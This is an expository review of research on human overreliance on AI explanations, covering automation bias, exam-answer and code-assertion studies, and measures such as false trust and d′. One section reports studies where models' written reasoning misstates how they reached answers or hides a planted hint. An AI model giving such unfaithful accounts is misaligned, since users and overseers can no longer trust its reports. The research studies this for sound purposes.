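# Overreliance on AI interpretations and its effects on what people find plausible and important

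## What it means to rely on an AI's interpretation

An AI interpretation is an AI system's account of what some material means or does. Examples include an explanation of a computer program, a summary of a contract, and the reasons for a suggested diagnosis. People use these accounts because the material is long or technical, and the accounts are often good enough. Overreliance means relying on an account more than its quality justifies.

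Suppose an office manager inherits a short program from a former colleague. She cannot read code, so she pastes the program into a chatbot and asks what it does. The chatbot replies that the program copies files older than ninety days from a shared folder to an archive, then deletes the originals to free up space. This is nearly right, but the program deletes the originals even when the copy has failed, for instance because the archive disk is full. The manager considers whether ninety days suits her department, decides that it does, and runs the program.

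The reply changed her judgement of plausibility, meaning how likely she thinks it is that a claim is true. She now thinks it very likely that her old files will be safe in the archive. The reply also changed her judgement of importance, meaning how much attention, weight or priority she gives to something. She thought about the ninety-day limit because the reply mentioned it, and gave no thought to a failed copy because nothing in the reply suggested it. Finally, the reply changed what she did. Each of these changes can happen without the others. She might have believed the reply and still tried the program on a spare folder first, or doubted it and run the program anyway because she had a deadline. A study that asks only whether people found an explanation convincing therefore doesn't measure what they paid attention to or what they did.

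### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on or adopting an AI output, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. In this account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*), so someone can rely heavily on a system they do not much trust.

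Overreliance means adopting an AI output that is wrong, or handing over a judgement that the system is not fit to make. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Because this is a pattern across many decisions, researchers usually count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately. Interpretations are harder to count this way because one reply can contain several claims, some right and some wrong.

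Lee and See call trust in a system calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. When trust has what they call low specificity, a person holds one general opinion of a system and does not distinguish the functions it performs well from those it performs badly. People seem likely to trust a chatbot this way when it explains programs, letters and X-rays in the same window.

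### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's suggestions over contrary evidence, or to miss what the aid does not flag. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes these two errors. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it.

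Skitka had 80 undergraduates work through a simulation of flying tasks. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

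In a questionnaire afterwards, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's directives had been correct, when in fact 94% had been. Yet they had followed mistaken directives that they could have caught by looking at the gauges. Because they gave these estimates at the end, some students may have trusted the aid more while they were working. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that overreliance is simply too much trust.

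*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same two errors among people using software that warns of mistakes in drug orders. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than without the software.

Both errors can also occur with interpretations. The manager made an omission error, because the chatbot's reply left out the failed copy and she overlooked it too. She would have made a commission error if the reply had stated that the archive program never deletes anything and she had acted on that without looking further. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, because every summary or explanation leaves out most of its material, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a point is absent because it does not matter or because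 the AI missed it.

### Why an interpretation is harder to check than a bare answer

A manager who asks a chatbot to interpret a program can't check the answer the way she could check a temperature forecast, by looking at a thermometer the next day. Her surest check is to have somebody read the program, which is the work she gave the chatbot.

Even people who could test an explanation may not bother. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI's suggested answer. Some participants also saw a short argument for that answer. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI, only 2% on this task described using the argument to check its answer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that checking took too much effort on questions this hard.

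Language models also write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is right, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this polish for reliability. The worry is reasonable, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language strengthens automation bias, though it considers the effect plausible.

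Another difficulty is that an explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on explaining language software, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its answer. Readers easily confuse the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more strictly, as convincing people that the system's answer is right, regardless of whether it is right or the explanation is faithful.

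*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometry problem that shows how a faithful explanation differs from a convincing one. A right triangle has legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, so its third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 and its perimeter is 30. Suppose the question also includes a false hint, "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and a model copies it and answers 32. If the model explains, "I used the total given in the question", the explanation is faithful and shows the reader where to look for the error, though the answer is still wrong. If it instead derives 32 through Pythagoras' theorem and leaves out the hint, the explanation is unfaithful, but it will convince anyone who doesn't redo the last addition.

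A model can also give an unfaithful explanation for a right answer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined a kind of lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60) with features that calculate the addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as children learn to do. A reader would see nothing wrong with that description. Developers face this difficulty too, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that they do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

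How often this happens is less certain. In tests that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers planted an answer in the question and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Faithfulness hardly matters to the office manager, who needs the account to be true of the program, however the chatbot arrived at it. It matters more when an AI gives reasons for a verdict, such as a diagnosis or a judgement on a research proposal, because people use the reasons to decide whether to accept the verdict. Good reasons may support the verdict on their own merits, but they don't prove that the system used them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose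 that people treat such reasons as arguments to weigh, rather than as a record of how the model decided. This is hard for readers without training. According to the same paper, a layperson may find an explanation full of medical terms convincing where a doctor would see the flaw in it.

### From control rooms to explanations

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem of checking a capable machine long before language models, in a study of operators in automated industrial plants. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. If the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated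 the job because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also observed that skills fade without practice, so the person who must take over in an emergency may no longer be good at the job.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for failures in the use of automation that researchers still use. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which commonly follows too many false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Lee and See describe one case of misuse aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

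Explanations seemed likely to help people tell an AI's good advice from bad, because they gave people reasons to check. In several experiments, people did make better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations, but they may only have been agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone judged 51.1% correctly, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will tend to raise their scores, whether or not it helps them judge its advice.

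Bansal and colleagues set up a fairer test. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered the law school logic questions. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model that is small by today's standards. The researchers chose the items so that its accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, was close to that of unaided people. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either a highlighted part of the review or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by one of the researchers.

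On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants got 89% right when they saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, leaving the average almost unchanged. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the items the AI got wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

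Bansal and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to experts in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. The explanations they tested were also static and much cruder than what a chatbot now writes. But the experiment established that a study of explanations has to show that people working with the AI are more accurate than the AI alone, not just that they agree with it more or become more accurate than they were.

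### When deferring is reasonable

The same experiments give good grounds for using an AI's advice. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong directives, yet they responded correctly to 88.67 out of 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it. The aid was right so often that its help outweighed the errors it caused.

Checking also takes time. Suppose that a chatbot's explanations of programs are wrong one time in twenty, and that a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error. A person who checks everything spends an average of 200 minutes for each error found. That time is well spent if the error would wipe out a department's files, but not if it would only put the wrong colour on a chart. Someone who skips the check for the chart is deferring sensibly, even though they will sometimes adopt a wrong answer.

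This makes the definition of overreliance slightly awkward, because it counts every wrong output a person adopts, even when the person was following the best policy available to them. Whether the person made a mistake also depends on whether they had reason to doubt the output and whether a check was available that was worth the effort. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on their screens. The office manager had no such check at hand, but she could have asked a colleague who reads code, and probably should have, because the program deletes files.

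Heavy use of an AI's explanations does not by itself show overreliance. A programmer who accepts nine explanations in ten is relying on the AI appropriately if those nine are right and the tenth is wrong, while one who accepts only half may be rejecting correct explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues want overreliance to become a central concern of AI research. They acknowledge that the known cases of harm are often isolated, which they attribute partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance on language models. They do not expect better models to remove the problem, because errors become more convincing and harder to detect as they become rarer.

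## Judging AI answers to exam problems one cannot solve

To measure overreliance, researchers need AI answers that they know to be right or wrong, and participants who cannot easily check them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. They recruited high school graduates online, expecting them to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Participants who can solve a problem may ignore the explanation, and the experiment would then mostly measure what they already knew.

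Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Four of the eight were wrong. The researchers chose this high error rate because people who accept every answer appear to judge well when an AI is nearly always right. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Some saw only the problem and the answer. Others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, meaning the text it produced while working on the problem, or a summary of it, which is closer to what commercial chatbots show. In the last two conditions, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an explanation after R1 had answered. This was either an argument that the answer was right or a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

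One problem was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. In the two-sided explanation, V3 gave a valid solution, then added that the answer would be π²/4 + 2 if one intermediate step came out as −1 instead of 1. V3 had not found any such error, but the prompt required a case against every answer, so it listed mistakes that R1 might have made.

### The four outcomes

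A participant can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong. For the people who saw reasoning traces, the rates that Palod and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepts | 75 | 54 |
| Participant rejects | 25 | 46 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. These participants accepted 75 right answers and rejected 46 wrong ones, so their accuracy was 121 out of 200, or 60.5%. The correct acceptance rate, also called recall, is the share of right answers that people accepted, here 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, here 54%. It is the most direct measure of overreliance. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, here 75 out of 129, or 58.1%.

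Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For traces, this was 54 out of 129, or 41.9%. Despite its name, the measure describes people's judgements, not an attitude. It also depends on how often the AI is right. If the same people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones out of every 1,000 they saw. False trust would fall to 7.4%, although they would be no better at spotting mistakes.

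If half the answers were wrong, a reader can calculate the false acceptance rate from precision and recall. For two-sided explanations, precision was 59.1% and recall 67.7%, so people accepted 40.9 wrong answers for every 59.1 right ones. The false acceptance rate is therefore 67.7 × 40.9 / 59.1, or about 47%. The same calculation gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for traces, 52% for summaries and 58% for arguments in favour. Palod and colleagues also report these rates directly, but their figures differ from the derived ones by about a percentage point because the paper's tables are slightly inconsistent.

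### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

Someone who accepts every answer accepts 100% of the correct ones but shows no ability to tell them from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called discrimination, from a person's general readiness to accept answers. It assumes that each answer seems correct to the person to some degree, and that the person accepts any answer for which this impression passes a threshold. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers make a stronger impression than some correct ones.

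Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two average impressions, measured in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). Response bias, written c, shows where the threshold lies. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply both to AI advice. In their version a negative c means that people tend to accept advice and a positive c that they tend to reject it. The formulas are:

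d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 54% becomes 0.10 and 75% becomes 0.67. For reasoning traces, d′ is therefore 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57, and c is about −0.39. Applying the formulas to the rates that Palod and colleagues report directly gives the last two columns of this table:

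| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
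| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

All five groups did poorly at the task. With no response bias, a d′ of 0.57 corresponds to about 61% accuracy, compared with 84% for a d′ of 2.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw reasoning traces distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations (d′ of 0.57 against 0.54), and reached the same accuracy. Those who saw traces were readier to accept both right and wrong answers, so they recognised more of the right ones and missed more of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

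Two supporting claims also conflict with the paper's own tables. Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but summaries did too. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, yet false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. In a note, they suggest that these people knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it implies that every kind of explanation helped people somewhat.

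The paper also reports F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, for situations where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Palod and colleagues list 0.606 for two-sided explanations and 0.589 for traces. But their formula gives 0.608 for traces when applied to the precision and recall they report.

Whether it is a fault to accept answers more readily depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose again that the AI is right nine times in ten, and that people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. People reading traces would judge 72% of answers correctly, and people reading two-sided explanations 66%. Two-sided explanations could still be preferable if a wrong answer were dangerous, because people reading them would catch more of the mistakes.

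### What a sample of this size can show

Palod and colleagues compared each condition with two-sided explanations, using a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly (p = .032). People who read a one-sided argument had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .017). People who saw traces did not differ significantly from those who saw two-sided explanations in accuracy (p = .933) or in accepting wrong answers (p = .139). The researchers did not report a test of traces against the answer alone, which they would need to say that traces failed to help.

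Even the two significant results are fragile. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression included twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about .004.

The values of d′ are just as uncertain. Each has a margin of error of about 0.36 in either direction, without accounting for the fact that each person made eight judgements. Even the difference between 0.16 for the answer alone and 0.57 for traces could be due to chance, as could the differences in how readily people accepted answers. By comparison, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with about 309 participants on average. The best-supported difference is that people accept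 more wrong answers after a one-sided argument than after a two-sided explanation. Finding out whether two-sided explanations help on other tasks takes separate experiments on reducing overreliance.

Testing whether explanations affect discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, requires checking whether they change people's response to right advice and to wrong advice by different amounts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this test for explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ between right and wrong advice (p = .387). Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in discrimination or readiness to accept advice across 16 conditions from earlier experiments in which people saw AI explanations.

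### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy was 58.9% with traces and 56.7% with two-sided explanations, and false trust was lowest with traces. On problems they thought they might solve, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations, 61.7% with traces, and 47.4% with the answer alone. Participants who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation, at 80.0%. These subgroups are small, and the ranking of explanation types within them could easily change in another sample.

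After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. Yet R1 had produced the answers and V3 had written the arguments, so the arguments could not be records of how R1 reached them. The traces were R1's own text, although such text may not accurately show how a model reached its answer either.

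When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, those rates were 35.6% and 66.7%. The published rates imply that people found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. Finding a trace helpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right, but people seem to have treated it as strong evidence. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful to be consistent with having accepted the answer.

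### Measuring whether people change their minds

Accepting an AI's answer does not always mean relying on it. If a student already thinks the answer is B and the AI also chooses B, researchers cannot tell from her final answer whether the AI influenced her. This mattered little in the exam study, where most participants had no answer of their own, but in many other tasks people start with an opinion.

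Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice and then let them revise. They leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The remaining cases give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right.
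- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose someone answers 20 true-or-false questions, then sees the AI's answers and can change their own. On eight questions, the person was wrong and the AI was right. The person switches to the AI's answer on six of these, so relative AI reliance is 6/8, or 75%. On four questions, the person was right and the AI was wrong. The person keeps the right answer on only one of these, so relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 25%. On the other eight, the person and the AI gave the same answer, which was right six times and wrong twice, and the person changes nothing.

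The usual way of counting acceptances gives a different result for the same person. The AI was wrong on six questions, and the person's final answer matched the AI's on five, so the false acceptance rate is 83%. But on two of those five, the person had the wrong answer from the start, so the AI failed to correct the mistake but did not cause it.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions, much as correct and false acceptance can rise together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to right advice more readily (higher relative AI reliance) than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case. But they also gave up right answers more readily (lower relative self-reliance) than people who saw no explanation.

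Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they respond to it. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted correct advice that contradicted their first answer in only 34% of cases, and rejected incorrect advice that contradicted it in 80%. They tended to reject advice, while Palod and colleagues' participants tended to accept it. The tasks differed in many ways, so this comparison cannot show why, but people who have committed to an answer are likely to defend it. Studies that use the switch-based ratios may therefore find less overreliance than occurs among people who go straight to a chatbot.

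### Gaps in the measures

None of these measures suits a reply that is only partly right. A user may accept its argument and ignore its recommendation, or do the reverse, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is unclear which should count as reliance. They propose measuring how much of the output a person adopts, for instance by comparing a draft written before the AI helped with the final version. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of the switch-based approach that separately records whether the explanation was correct, since an AI can give a right answer for wrong reasons.

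Long conversations make reliance hard to measure for a different reason. Over an hour, a chatbot may suggest which options to consider and which terms to use, and the user may adopt both before making any decision that a researcher could record. The researcher then has no independent first answer to compare with the last one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how a person's position changes from turn to turn. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly study one-off interactions and have paid little attention to reliance over time.

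Researchers can't calculate a false acceptance rate for a question that has no wrong answer, and whether to leave a job may be such a question. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies which AI advisers people choose for personal and moral advice when the advisers' decisions and values match their own to different degrees. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its results, such as whether the person achieved their goal, if necessary weeks later. Their approach covers many more uses of AI, but results also depend on luck, so a person who took sound advice to join a company that then collapsed would count as having overrelied on the AI.

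These measures also don't show what people treat as important. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether a definite claim on the screen was correct, whereas the office manager had no claim about failed copies to accept or reject.

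## Programmers judging AI-written checks and the comments that explain them

Unlike most participants in the exam study, programmers who judge a single line of code can check it themselves by reading it and trying it on examples. Their judgement matters because some researchers want programmers to review short checks instead of whole programs. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that AI now writes code faster than people can review it. He proposes that AI also write precise statements of what the code should do, which a computer can compare with the code. But only the person who wanted the program can judge whether those statements are right. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers make that judgement.

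### A check with two mistakes

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true when the program reaches it. If the condition is false, the program stops with an error. A postcondition assertion checks a condition on a function's result.

Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function called has_close_elements, which takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. A language model proposes an assertion in three parts, where `ret` is the function's result:

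- `not ret or` means that the assertion passes at once if the function returned False. If it returned True, the rest must hold.
- `any(abs(j-i) < threshold` means that at least one pair of numbers, i and j, must differ by less than the threshold.
- `for i in numbers for j in numbers if i != j)` means that the pairs can come from anywhere in the list, except that i and j must not be equal.

The final condition should stop the program from comparing a number with itself, which means excluding pairs from the same position in the list. Instead, it excludes pairs with the same value. Suppose the list is [2.0, 2.0] and the threshold is 0.5. The two numbers are 0 apart, so the function correctly returns True. But the list has no two unequal numbers, so the assertion fails and stops the program even though the result is right. The mistake is easy to miss, partly because programmers often use i and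 j for positions.

The first part contains the other mistake. For the list [1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.3, the function should return True because 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart. If a faulty version returns False, the assertion passes without comparing any numbers, so a function that returned False for every list would always pass.

The assertion passes on both examples in the function's documentation, which *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reprints, so they would not expose either mistake. One example is the six-number list above, with the result True. The other is [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.5 and the result False. To find the mistakes, a programmer has to think of a list with two equal numbers, or ask what happens when the function wrongly returns False.

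In the experiment, an assertion is correct if it never rejects a right result, and complete to the extent that it catches wrong ones. Experts can misjudge completeness too. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

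### The experiment

The 86 participants were Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged 10 items in an online survey. Each item showed a short function, its documentation and an assertion about its result. The programmers were to assume that the function was correct. They said whether the assertion was correct and how completely it captured the function's behaviour, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

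The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a set of small programming problems that OpenAI published for testing code-writing models. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study by Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*

Each assertion appeared in five versions, four of them with a comment that explained it in English. One function, called common, returns a sorted list of the numbers that two lists share, with no repeats. Its correct assertion requires every number in the result to appear in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of repeats. The five versions were:

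- **Exact:** the comment gives the same conditions as the assertion.
- **Too strict:** the comment adds a condition, here that each number must appear exactly once in both original lists.
- **Too loose:** the comment omits a condition, here that the result has no repeats.
- **Wrong:** the comment adds one condition and omits another. Here it requires the result to contain all the shared numbers, which the assertion does not check, and leaves out the sorting.
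- **None:** the programmer sees only the function and the assertion.

### Accepting wrong assertions

Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions, but they also accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they were mistaken.

Under the signal detection formulas, the rates of 74% and 49% give a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −0.33, close to the values for exam participants who read reasoning traces. The gap between the two rates reflects a tendency to accept assertions. Without that tendency, but with the same discrimination, programmers would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly, so they would still have been wrong on more than a third of the assertions.

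Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may favour AI output, or that finding a fault may take more mental effort than confirming that a statement is correct. The experiment included no assertions written by people, so it cannot show whether AI authorship mattered. The response times fit the mental-effort explanation. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. On correct assertions, right and wrong judgements took about the same time.

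As in the exam study, how much harm this readiness does depends on the AI's accuracy. In tests by Endres and colleagues, between 63% and 77% of GPT-4's assertions were correct, depending on the instructions it received. If 77% are correct and programmers accept correct and incorrect assertions at the rates above, they would judge 68% of the assertions correctly, fewer than if they accepted them all. Their review would still help, because 17% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong, compared with 23% without review.

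Neither programming experience nor familiarity with assertions predicted accuracy. The programmers were somewhat better at rating completeness. Among correct assertions, they tended to rate those that would catch more faulty programs higher. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers understand completeness intuitively, but the correlation was only 0.18, too weak to rely on a single programmer's rating.

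### What the comments did

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, though the researchers had predicted before the experiment that they would help. Programmers spent 11 to 20 seconds longer on items with comments. The lack of improvement is less surprising because an exact comment still leaves the reader to judge whether the check is right. For has_close_elements, it would read that if the function returns True, two unequal numbers in the list are closer than the threshold. The reader would still have to notice that equal numbers should count too.

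Too-loose comments seem to have done some harm. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with them than with exact comments (p = .037). Programmers were also more confident with too-loose comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = .005). The paper's summary attributes these effects to "low-quality" explanations, but the researchers report them only for too-loose comments, not for too-strict or wrong ones.

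The finding about confidence is the stronger of the two. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Because they compared three kinds of flawed comment with the exact kind, a correction would require a p-value below about .017. Accuracy was 54.3% with too-loose comments and 62.7% with no comment, but each figure is based on roughly 140 judgements, so the difference could be due to chance. Readers may have felt surer of their judgement because a comment that leaves out a condition makes the assertion sound simpler than it is.

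Comments did help in a study of a different task. In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write C programs and assertions about them. Verification software checked the assertions, and the researchers turned those that passed into plain-English comments in the programs. Online workers answered ten multiple-choice questions. For each question, at least 20 people saw the comments and at least 20 others did not. Accuracy was higher with comments on eight questions and the same on the other two. On one question, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy was 40% without comments and 100% with them.

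The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Wu and colleagues based each question on a verified assertion, so readers could often find the answer in a comment that software had already checked. In the other experiment, programmers had to decide whether the assertion was right, and an accurate description of an assertion doesn't show whether it is right. The verification in *Viverra* covers only a reduced version of each program, in which loops run at most five times, and Wu and colleagues warn that a few verified facts may lead users to think the whole program is correct.

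Comments also affect how much AI-written code programmers use. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem, then showed them a solution by GPT-4 and let them revise their own. Those who saw a solution with comments submitted code more similar to it than those who saw one without comments (p = .027), whatever their expertise. The similarity measure ignored any comments they copied. Every AI solution was correct, so using more of it was not a mistake, and the study cannot show whether comments would also make people adopt faulty code.

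### How programmers looked for mistakes

To find out how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 responses, the programmer read the English documentation or comment first and then looked to the code for confirmation. Programmers often checked an assertion by looking in it for each condition from the documentation, a method the researchers call clause comparison.

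Comparing clauses works well when a condition is missing. For example, the function any_int should return True only if all three of its inputs are whole numbers and one of them is the sum of the other two. Its incorrect assertion left out the whole-number requirement, and 75% of the survey participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong. Programmers in the think-aloud sessions noticed the omission when they compared clauses.

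Clause comparison is much less useful when every condition seems to be present but one of them is wrong. The incorrect assertion for `common` compares the function's result with a list of its own. To build that list, it goes through the first input list, keeps each number that also appears in the second and occurs exactly once in the function's result, then sorts them. If the input lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion keeps both 1s and fails because [1] doesn't match [1, 1]. A reader who looks for "shared", "sorted" and "no repeats" will find something that resembles each. Only 10% of survey participants recognised this assertion as incorrect, and 17.6% recognised the incorrect one for `has_close_elements`.

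A counterexample, an input for which the assertion gives the wrong result, would expose either mistake. But programmers mostly looked for one after they had become suspicious. They used an example that made the assertion fail in 18 of the 29 responses in which they judged it incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a suspicion they had reached some other way. A programmer who has matched every clause has little reason to look for a counterexample.

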